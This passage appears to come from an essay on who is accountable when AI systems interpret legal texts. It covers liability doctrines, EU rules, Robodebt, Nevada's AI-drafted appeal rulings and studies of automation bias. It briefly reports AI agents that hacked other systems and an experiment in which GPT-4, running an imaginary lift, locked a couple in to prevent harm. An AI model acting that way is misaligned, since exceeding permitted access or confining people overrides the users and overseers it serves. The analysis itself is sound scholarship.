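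Vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs, requires a relationship like employment and a wrong committed in the course of the work. The doctrine fits AI poorly because the law does not regard software as a person who can commit a wrong. Rivers avoided this difficulty by treating the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement. This approach also helps the claimant, since a company can hardly argue that its own website exceeded its authority. The comparison with employers is therefore more useful for explaining why deployers should pay than for describing how courts reach that result.

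The developer's position is less settled. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement for Anthropic's public share offering, in which the company warns investors that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the business using it. Anthropic also expects it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Blycha and colleagues stress that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it comes about, so a deployer cannot escape liability because its agent is unpredictable. Mr Ortiz could therefore use the agency's own test results against it. It is harder to prove what the defendant should have done differently, because the claimant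 cannot see inside the model. But for a misreading, it could be enough to show that a cheap test on old files would have exposed the error.

Product liability does not require carelessness. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a kind of damage the law covers, and that the defect caused it. This makes it a strong option for someone injured by a machine. But a misread statute or contract mostly costs people money, and product liability usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

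### Four paths through the American courts

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes four paths by which American courts have begun to hold AI companies responsible. Two of them weaken defences that technology companies have relied on:

- **Section 230.** This part of a 1996 statute protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the judge held that it does not protect design decisions, such as features that maximise engagement. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as its own expression.
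- **The First Amendment.** A company may argue that its chatbot's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old's suicide, the judge was not prepared to accept that "at this stage".

The other two give claimants something to sue for:

- **Product liability.** The court in *Garcia* also treated the chatbot as a product, so the family could bring claims about its design.
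- **Agency.** In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants challenged software that employers used to screen them.

Blycha and colleagues record that the judge's 2024 ruling in *Mobley* only allowed a claim to proceed, and that the alleged agent was Workday, the screening software's vendor, acting for employers. Hilbert therefore overstates the ruling in writing that the company in the case was liable as the principal of its screening AI. The case supports making a vendor answer alongside its customers, but it does not establish that an AI can be anybody's agent in law.

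None of the four cases involved interpreting a legal text. Section 230 may matter least for an AI interpreter, because it writes its own reasons rather than passing on someone else's post.

Hilbert thinks one principle explains all four paths. People choose every machine-learning system's objective, and then its training data, its instructions, where it is used and how to respond when it fails. Nobody chooses the particular output, just as the maker of a die chooses its sides and balance but not how it will land. Hilbert would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and by what it knew or should have known.

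In Mrs Hale's case, the developer shaped how the model reads ordinary English, the software company wrote the model's instructions for benefit claims, and the agency decided which cases to give it. If the software company had instructed the model to resolve every doubt against the claimant, Hilbert would presumably assign the company a large share of the responsibility for the strict reading. If the agency had asked for that instruction, its share would be larger still.

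Intention matters less to this argument than the title suggests. A developer that trained a model to predict text had no intentions about disabled adults or their supplement. To hold the developer responsible, Hilbert has to ask what it should have foreseen, which is the usual question in negligence. But the list of decisions would still be useful to a tribunal, which could ask who made each one and why.

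Hilbert concedes that the courts still have trouble dividing responsibility among several firms, proving fault inside an opaque model, handling faults that appear only after deployment, and acting quickly enough. One remedy he considers for the first problem is a common fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60% of that fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would compensate people sooner, but nobody would have to explain what went wrong.

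### When one company's agent deals with another's

Blycha and colleagues expect more trouble as AI agents start to deal with each other on behalf of different organisations. They argue that whenever an agent acts, the law must be able to establish whom it acted for, whether that person had the authority and legal capacity to do the act, what rights and duties followed, how to enforce them, and who is liable for any loss. They call the lack of fast, reliable answers the "legal attribution gap". The gap also concerns gains, including ownership of the data an agent produces.

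Suppose a supermarket's AI purchasing agent and a dairy's AI sales agent agree by message that "delivery by Friday" means by midnight. The lorry arrives at eleven on Friday night, finds the warehouse closed, and the milk spoils. To decide who bears the loss, a court must first find out whether either company had authorised its agent to decide what the clause meant. Some banks already block outside agents from their customers' accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley explained that there were no agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer had authorised or deciding who is liable.

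Blycha and colleagues compare the person responsible for an AI agent with a parent. The law can make parents responsible for a child's conduct because they can keep up with what the child does, and the child learns from being corrected. But an AI agent can act thousands of times before anyone looks, and penalizing its owner does not by itself change what it does next. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, and legal terms that software can check before each act. They were still testing the design in simulations when they published it.

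A registry would have helped with OpenClaw's unidentified operator, but Blycha and colleagues want answers faster than the law has usually needed them. Courts have always decided after the event whether a sales representative had authority, and a late answer is often good enough for two companies arguing over one delivery. It is much less useful when an agent has applied the same bad reading to ten thousand contracts before the first hearing. Mrs Hale's refusal letter has the agency's name on it, so attribution is not the main difficulty in her case.

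### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for both developers and deployers, although many do not apply yet. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers of "high-risk" systems must ensure that the systems meet the Act's requirements. Deployers, who use those systems, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people affected by the decisions, according to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

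Both kinds of official interpretation discussed so far can count as high-risk. The European Commission's examples include a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit, and a system that helps a court apply the law to the facts of a case. A tool that only searches a database by keyword does not count as high-risk.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation in July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. If Mrs Hale lived in Belgium, her agency would not yet have to follow the rules for deployers. Even once those rules apply, six months of logs may not be enough for an appeal that takes a year.

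The rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most AI interpreters, are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was already looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other systems.

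A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to decide who in the company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance. That could reduce the problem of many hands, because a regulator would know whom to question. But the code is about "systemic" risks, and misreading a benefit rule in one country is unlikely to be one of them.

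A fine from the Commission does not compensate anyone, but Europeans will be able to seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product and treats a company that sells software under its own brand as the manufacturer.

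The directive helps the claimant in several ways. Once she has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability, or avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was software still under its control.

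Under that rule, Matthias's lift manufacturer could not use its excuse if it still controlled the lift's software. A company can still avoid liability through a defence that resembles Matthias's argument, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time.

The directive's main weakness for legal interpretation is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A claimant can recover lost money only if it results from one of these. Someone poisoned because an AI system misread a dosage instruction would have a claim, but Moffatt would not, and neither would Mrs Hale unless losing the supplement had made her ill. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear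 the losses from its agent.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful here. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault-based claims under national law, which can cover lost money, easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify regulation, and members of the European Parliament have since argued about reviving it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian socialist Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

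In the debate that Stanciuc reports, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The new Product Liability Directive already covers van Sparrentak's example. Kokalari's reply does not help someone who has lost money, because the AI Act regulates companies and does not set out a right to damages. A European in Moffatt's position would still have to rely on national contract or negligence law, without the new rules on disclosure and presumptions.

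### Rules that developers write for their own models

Moffatt's case involved a company's policy and a chatbot that the company had chosen. Developers are in a similar position when their models interpret principles that the developers wrote. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI has published and revised its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic asks Claude to read unclear passages in the way that makes the constitution most coherent, given its text and the company's explanations. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own basic rules at the top, and directs the model to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording.

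Very general rules leave a lot to the interpreter's judgment. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a virus lockdown, the model locked them in.

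He and colleagues also measured how often models disagree. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution, from 2023, reworded each as a requirement, and asked five open models whether responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

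These numbers overstate the problem somewhat. One dissenter out of five was enough to count as disagreement, and the original rules were for choosing the better of two responses, which is easier than deciding whether a single response complies. Many of the conversations probably had little to do with the rule being applied. The models were also smaller and older than today's best. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that publishing a rule determines how a model will apply it.

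Disagreement fell when He and colleagues told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example by reading them narrowly or according to their purpose. Rewriting the rules reduced it more. In a separate test, a single model judged compliance under twelve interpretive strategies, and small edits to the rules brought its disagreement with itself close to zero. One edit changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery into a duty not to "promote or condone" them. I think this changes the meaning substantially, because a response that describes slavery without condemning it could break the original rule and satisfy the edited one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the edits, however, saw no substantial change in meaning. An agency that wanted to change a regulation in this way would normally have to publish the proposal and consider objections.

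He and colleagues argue that developers' rules lack the safeguards of public law, such as elections, judicial review and a record of why the rule-makers chose their words. Anthropic's 2026 constitution partly answers the last complaint by explaining the company's reasons at length. The company had also experimented with public participation in a project where about 1,000 American adults cast more than 38,000 votes on possible principles. But the participants could not remove anyone who ignored the result, or go to court to challenge a model's interpretation of the principles they had chosen.

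For most purposes this is no worse than Air Canada's refund policy. A company may write rules for its own product, and customers who dislike them can complain, sue or leave. The objection is stronger when a developer's rules influence how its model interprets someone else's rules. One of the 2023 rules was to give responses that "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". In a benefits office, caution could mean protecting public money, which favours the strict reading of "live alone", or protecting a disabled person from losing her income, which favours the generous one. The developer may never have considered the question, and it had no authority to interpret the statute.

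### Who each principal answers to

The law can usually find somebody to answer for an AI's reading, but the people who can question that person are often not the people whom the reading affects. In Mrs Hale's case, the main relationships look like this:

| Principal | Who can call it to account | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Customers, shareholders, regulators and courts | Leave, sell their shares, impose fines or award damages |
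| Software company | The agency, as its customer, and courts | Cancel the contract or award damages |
| Agency | Tribunals, courts, Congress and the President | Reverse its decisions, cut its budget or dismiss its head |
| President | Voters and Congress | Elect someone else, or impeach |

The developer's forums have other concerns. Shareholders want revenue, and regulators mostly ask whether the model is dangerous. The software company's most important customer is the agency, which may welcome a reading that saves money. Mrs Hale is not a customer of either company, and neither are the taxpayers who pay for the supplement and might reasonably prefer the strict reading.

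Elected officials can sometimes take a developer to court. Blycha and colleagues describe California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. California's attorney general is elected, so voters have some say in whether the state brings such cases. But this suit is about safety, and it would be strange for a state to sue a developer because its model had taken one side of a reasonable disagreement about a benefit rule.

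The difference matters for deference. In *Chevron*, the EPA changed its reading as a result of an election. Now suppose the developer releases a new version of its model, the software company installs it, and the system starts reading "live alone" generously. Thousands of people gain the supplement without an election, a new regulation or a decision by anyone at the agency. The President could answer for the result, but only as a minister answers for a clerical mistake he had no part in.

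The agency's system drafts a decision based on one meaning, whereas a dictionary lists several and leaves the official to choose. An official who never learns that there was a second reading has not chosen between them. This difference weakens the reply that judges and officials have always relied on private companies for help with language, and that nobody elects dictionary publishers.

To address this, the agency could insist on approving every new version, test each one on old files and, if the statute allows, issue a regulation that defines "live alone" before the system applies the phrase. Officials would then have chosen the meaning, and the system would have much less to interpret. But the agency cannot easily control how the model interprets ordinary words, because it is one customer among thousands and its contract is probably with the software company, not the developer. The head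 of the agency could explain to Mrs Hale's tribunal why she had kept the strict reading, but to explain why the system had produced that reading, she would have to ask the software company, which would have to ask the developer.

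## Whether a human signature carries accountability

Mrs Hale's tribunal will find a caseworker's signature on the refusal when it looks for someone to question. Governments usually rely on such signatures to make somebody answerable for what a machine drafted. Sign-off, meaning a human's formal adoption of a reading or decision that an AI drafted, is meant to give a forum someone to question and to put a check between the draft and the claimant. The signature identifies the caseworker even if she signed without reading, but it works as a check only if she was in a position to find a mistake and stop it.

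### What the signer needs

The caseworker needs enough time to review each draft before signing it. If she signs sixty drafts in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, even without breaks, to read the evidence, compare it with the statute and consider the draft. If caseworkers used to spend forty minutes on a similar file, the agency has little reason to believe they are still doing the same work.

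The caseworker also has to be competent to judge the draft, which gets harder as the systems improve. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) hid a negotiated term from readers of real contracts and asked them to predict it from the rest of the text. Experienced lawyers correctly predicted 59% of the terms, and language models 88%. A caseworker who reads less well than the system may still catch particular mistakes. For example, knowing that landlords leave old names on leases, she might notice that the draft wrongly counts Mr Ortiz's late wife as a resident. But the agency would need evidence that she does catch such mistakes.

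The caseworker needs the whole file as well as the draft's summary of it. Otherwise she can only check the system's reasoning against the system's own version of the facts. She should also know which other readings were available and where the system went wrong in tests.

Finally, she must be able to refuse. In Australia, an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool helps determine how much care older people get at home. Aged Care Guide reports that human assessors cannot override its result even when they disagree with it. Among requests for review, 132 led to a changed result and 92 to a confirmed one, while most of the others were withdrawn or invalid. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the tool's overall error rate is probably much lower than among these reviews. Still, an assessor who has to approve a result she thinks is wrong is not a check on the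 tool. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate voted to restore the assessors' power to override the tool, and that in July 2026 the minister promised human oversight of contested results.

A formal power to refuse can also be weak in practice. If each refusal requires a page of justification and each approval takes one click, a caseworker with sixty files will refuse few drafts.

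### Robodebt

The best-documented case of a legal misreading built into software is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 and pursued welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. It did not use AI in the modern sense; its crucial step was simple division. The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight. The software often had only an annual figure from the tax office, so it spread that amount evenly over the year, or over whatever period the employer had given.

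Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread the $13,000 total evenly over the year, attributing $500 to every fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented rate), it would calculate an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would be billed $2,600, plus a 10% penalty, without having been overpaid.

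Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt. Before the scheme, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most likely overpayments a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. Recipients had to disprove the figures online, sometimes for periods five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The compliance division's telephone number was deliberately left off the letters. Many people who confirmed their annual income were not warned that the software would average it.

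Lawyers and tribunal members identified the misreading repeatedly:

| Date | Legal view | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act | Told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, then sent Cabinet a proposal saying that it would not |
| Early 2017 | Another in-house lawyer advised that averaging was open to the department "as a last resort" | Used the advice to reassure the Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government |
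| Various dates | Tribunal members held that averages alone could not prove a debt | Corrected the individual cases, did not appeal and continued averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice called averaging impermissible | Left the advice as a draft and did not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence | Settled a court challenge and stopped relying on averages alone |

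The tribunal's members understood the error and could reverse a debt, but their first-level decisions were unpublished, and the department treated each one as a problem with a single file. An appeal like Mrs Hale's can therefore correct a machine's reading for one person while leaving it in force for everyone else.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government refunded $746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. It paid about $112 million in a first class action settlement, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 claimants will share the $475 million. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) also reports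 that some victims went without food or took their own lives.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. It also criticised the Ombudsman and other oversight bodies for failing to stop it. Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had signed the February briefing that mentioned the need for legislation. The commission found that, by not asking why that need had disappeared, he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

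Few individuals faced consequences beyond damage to their reputations. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct, but it was too late to discipline those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people, including Morrison. It found that Mark Withnell had acted corruptly by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four. It did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions to the investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court. Compelling people to talk can produce a fuller explanation, but it sometimes prevents a penalty. Taxpayers funded the refunds and settlements.

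A human signature on every debt notice would have changed little if staff had orders to average. In 2015 the department ran a pilot and a manual version in which staff handled the cases, and they still relied on the annual figures when recipients did not reply. There were also many signatures higher up, on ministerial briefings and on a letter from a department head assuring the Ombudsman that the system followed the law. Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging, so its approval was no check on whether averaging was lawful.

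### A minister's mind and a computer's letter

Australian courts have sometimes examined what a decision-maker did before signing. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) traces this approach to *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, had banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia to protect sites sacred to Aboriginal women. A statute required him to consider the public's representations first. Some of the material was for women only, so he had a female staff member read it and relied on her account. The developers challenged the ban, and the Federal Court held that he had not considered the material as the statute required.

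Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained. But the minister had to evaluate them himself, and could not "simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others". In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the court applied a similar duty to a minister who had cancelled two men's visas. It inferred that he had not properly considered the cases, partly because he had spent at most 43 minutes on more than 700 pages. A court could make the same inference about a caseworker's eight minutes if the statute required her to consider the evidence personally.

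*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that this emphasis on thought can also hurt a citizen. The tax office sent Mr Pintarich a computer-generated letter saying that a lump sum of about $839,000 would clear his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed interest. The official responsible for the letter had used a template and had not decided to waive the interest. As Hall & Wilcox's *The adequacy of judicial review* explains, the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process and an outward expression of it, so the letter was not a decision and did not bind the office. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that complex decisions without human thought were becoming unremarkable.

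In *Tickner*, a decision was invalid because the official had not thought enough, whereas in *Pintarich* the lack of thought meant there was no decision for the taxpayer to enforce. An agency might therefore disown a favourable letter by showing that no human had considered it, even though the agency had chosen to automate its letters. The tribunal in the Air Canada case more sensibly treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement.

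David Tan, in an abstract reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), would get round the problem by counting an automated output as a decision if outsiders would understand the agency's conduct as the product of a thinking person. Mr Pintarich's letter would probably pass that test. But passing it should not also satisfy a duty like Tickner's, which requires an official to examine the case, because the test concerns only how the output looks to its recipient. The law can hold an agency to its letters and still require a human to think before the agency sends a harmful one.

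### Reform after Robodebt

Australia now has a partial answer to *Pintarich*. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises officials who prepare new legislation that a computer needs express statutory authority to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also name, by title, a person with ultimate responsibility, usually a minister or the head of an agency. It typically assigns this responsibility by treating the computer's decisions as that person's own.

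This arrangement gives a claimant someone answerable without implying that anyone read the file, so it is less misleading than a caseworker's signature on an unread file. But it provides no check on individual decisions, so it suits calculations with clear inputs better than interpreting a phrase like "live alone". Under the guidance, agencies should get legal advice before automating a decision that calls for discretion or judgement.

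The general law on automated decisions that the Royal Commission recommended does not yet exist. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require human oversight and a power to override the machine in high-risk decisions, and would create a right to fast review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). She argued that the government's aged care fix was too narrow because it applies only to "clearly incorrect" results. That limit would matter a great deal for legal interpretation, where a defensible reading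 can still deserve a second opinion. The government is unlikely to support her bill while it develops its own safeguards.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. This should help people find out that a machine was involved, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking what the machine did.

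### Nevada's five-minute rulings

The US state of Nevada has built a system much like the one at Mrs Hale's agency. When someone appeals against a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In 2024 the state signed a contract with Google for a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, compares them with the law and drafts the ruling. The referee reviews the draft and either signs or revises it. If the referee revises it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Officials hoped to cut the work on a ruling from about three hours to five minutes.

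*Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, 2025) quotes an official who allowed two minutes for the AI and three to five for the referee to check its work. In a project description published by NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, Nevada emphasises that the tool is meant to help referees and not replace them. But a few minutes is very little time to compare a ruling with a hearing transcript and the documents, let alone consider whether the law allows another reading.

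The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that accuracy problems had delayed the tool's launch. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed information in the documents, though the department's director said both problems had been fixed. The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget. A later opinion article in the same outlet, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the department has introduced the tool and claimants cannot opt out.

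The public evidence of its performance comes from those tests, not from live appeals. The contract required the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers, and the department wanted a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, a thousand appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 60 of them, claimants and employers would receive 40 wrong rulings. That would be better than referees working alone if they got 50 wrong, but worse if they got only 20 wrong. The contract's target doesn't cover how many wrong drafts referees catch, which is the figure that matters most for sign-off.

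By March the department also expected human review to take between 10 and 30 minutes, much longer than it had estimated earlier. This makes the signature more credible but reduces the time saved, because the simplest rulings took only about ten minutes without AI. Skip Daly, a state senator, worried that referees would grow comfortable relying on the tool. A mistake they miss may be hard to undo. Experts quoted by Pasquale warned that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Pasquale takes this concern to be mainly about facts and credibility, which a referee could easily get wrong by trusting the tool's account of a hearing.

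### How well people check a machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive trust in a machine's advice. The evidence on it is mixed, partly because some experiments test whether people follow a machine too readily and others test whether they decide better with its help.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied real bail decisions in a randomised trial covering about 1,900 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. In only some cases, the judge received a computer's assessment of the risk that the person would miss court or commit another crime. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This is encouraging for human decision-makers, but a judge who receives a score still has to form a view, while a referee who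 receives a finished ruling can simply sign it.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias among officials in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants faced a hypothetical personnel decision and received a prediction about the candidates from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm to select families for fraud checks, which may have made them warier of algorithms than usual. The result does not show whether people check either source well enough.

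Studies that deliberately include wrong advice come closer to testing sign-off. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The figures compare correct advice with wrong advice, so they don't measure how accurate each group would have been without any. They suggest that experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but less than one might hope.

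A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues used a language model, which is closer to the agency's system. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with a chatbot's advice. One group saw sound advice throughout, while the other saw deliberate errors in three cases. The group shown errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. The trial was small and concerned medicine, but the doctors knew that such systems make mistakes and still missed some of the errors.

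The order of work may matter too. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in invented criminal cases. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before judging the case themselves than when they saw it afterwards. A caseworker could therefore write down her own reading of "live alone" before opening the draft. The agency would lose much of the time it had hoped to save, so it might reserve this step for refusals or a random sample of files.

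Most tasks in these experiments have correct answers, but even an alert caseworker would see nothing wrong in a draft based on the strict reading of "live alone".

### When the signer takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish gave this worry its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The official account emphasised the operators' mistakes, although a valve had failed and the control room displayed misleading information. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots, who had little practice flying manually in such conditions, lost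 control.

The idea concerns how forums divide the blame, and it applies even when the operators made mistakes, as they did in these cases. If Mr Ortiz's tribunal asks only why the caseworker missed the old lease, she will look careless. If it also asks who gave her sixty files a day, the head of the agency will have to explain the workload.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, for example by banning fully automated decisions or requiring "meaningful" human involvement. He found two problems with them. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms while shifting responsibility to front-line staff.

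Green does not conclude that humans should leave the process, but he would require an agency to show in advance that using the algorithm is appropriate and that its planned oversight works, with evidence the public can review. Nevada could meet part of this requirement by planting errors in old appeals and counting how many its referees catch. If they caught nearly all the errors in the time available, Green's objection would be much weaker there.

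His proposal may be too demanding for minor decisions, since careful trials cost money and a small office may never have enough cases to run one. But an agency that drafts thousands of refusals with AI can afford to test whether its staff notice the bad ones.

### Signing other people's drafts

Defenders of sign-off can point out that officials have long signed what others wrote, as when ministers sign letters from civil servants and judges issue opinions drafted by their clerks. A minister is still considered responsible for a letter she signs, even if someone else drafted it. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can sometimes be justified because it produces decent decisions with tolerable effort when officials have too much to do.

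This defence works well for the first purpose of sign-off. In 2025 two American federal judges had to withdraw orders that their staff had drafted with AI. The orders misquoted state law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. The judges' approval had failed as a check, but it was clear that they had to explain the errors, and they did so in letters to a senator who had inquired.

For the second purpose, the comparison with staff is weaker. A minister's letter has usually passed through several people who could lose a promotion over a bad mistake, and the minister can call in whoever drafted it. She may sign quickly because she is relying on their work. But Mrs Hale's caseworker may be the only person who has considered the file. Pasquale also thinks officials should work out the reasons themselves, because a legal ruling is supposed to reflect real engagement with the case.

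Parties who choose a private decision-maker may also object that they agreed to a human. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer of Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, asked a federal court in California to set aside an arbitrator's ruling against him, alleging that the arbitrator had relied on ChatGPT to write it. His evidence was circumstantial. According to the petition, the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT for other writing, and the ruling contained facts that were not in the record. He argued that the parties had agreed to a human arbitrator, who exceeded his powers if he handed the decision to a machine. The judge dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether it would have mattered.

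The case also shows how hard it is to prove that a signer did not do the work. Courts are generally reluctant to question judges or arbitrators about how they reached a decision, and a polished ruling looks much the same whoever wrote it. A public agency can make the proof easier by recording how long each draft stayed open, which documents the caseworker consulted and how often she changed the result. These records can be unfair to fast readers, and an agency could misuse them to push staff to work faster. But they would let Mrs Hale's tribunal tell a caseworker who chose the strict reading from one who had no real chance to consider the alternative. If the caseworker had no real chance, the tribunal should question whoever set her workload.

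## Whether audits and stated reasons can make up for missing sanctions

A tribunal can learn something about the caseworker from a log of how long each draft stayed open, but not whether the system interprets the statute well. To find that out, somebody has to test the system or examine its reasons. Audits and stated reasons are popular remedies partly because they work on a machine that nobody can punish. Auditors can question the system thousands of times, and Mrs Hale's tribunal can question its written reasons. Neither remedy is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but both may serve part of the same purpose. One reason to threaten officials with consequences is to make them find and fix their mistakes, and auditors can find mistakes without threatening anyone.

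### Showing that the agency followed its own rules

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, set a modest standard that they call procedural regularity. An agency meets it by announcing its rules and applying the same ones in every case. They list four properties:

1. The agency used the same policy for every decision.
2. It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew whose cases it would decide.
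3. The policy and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
4. If the process needs random choices, nobody with an interest in the result controls them.

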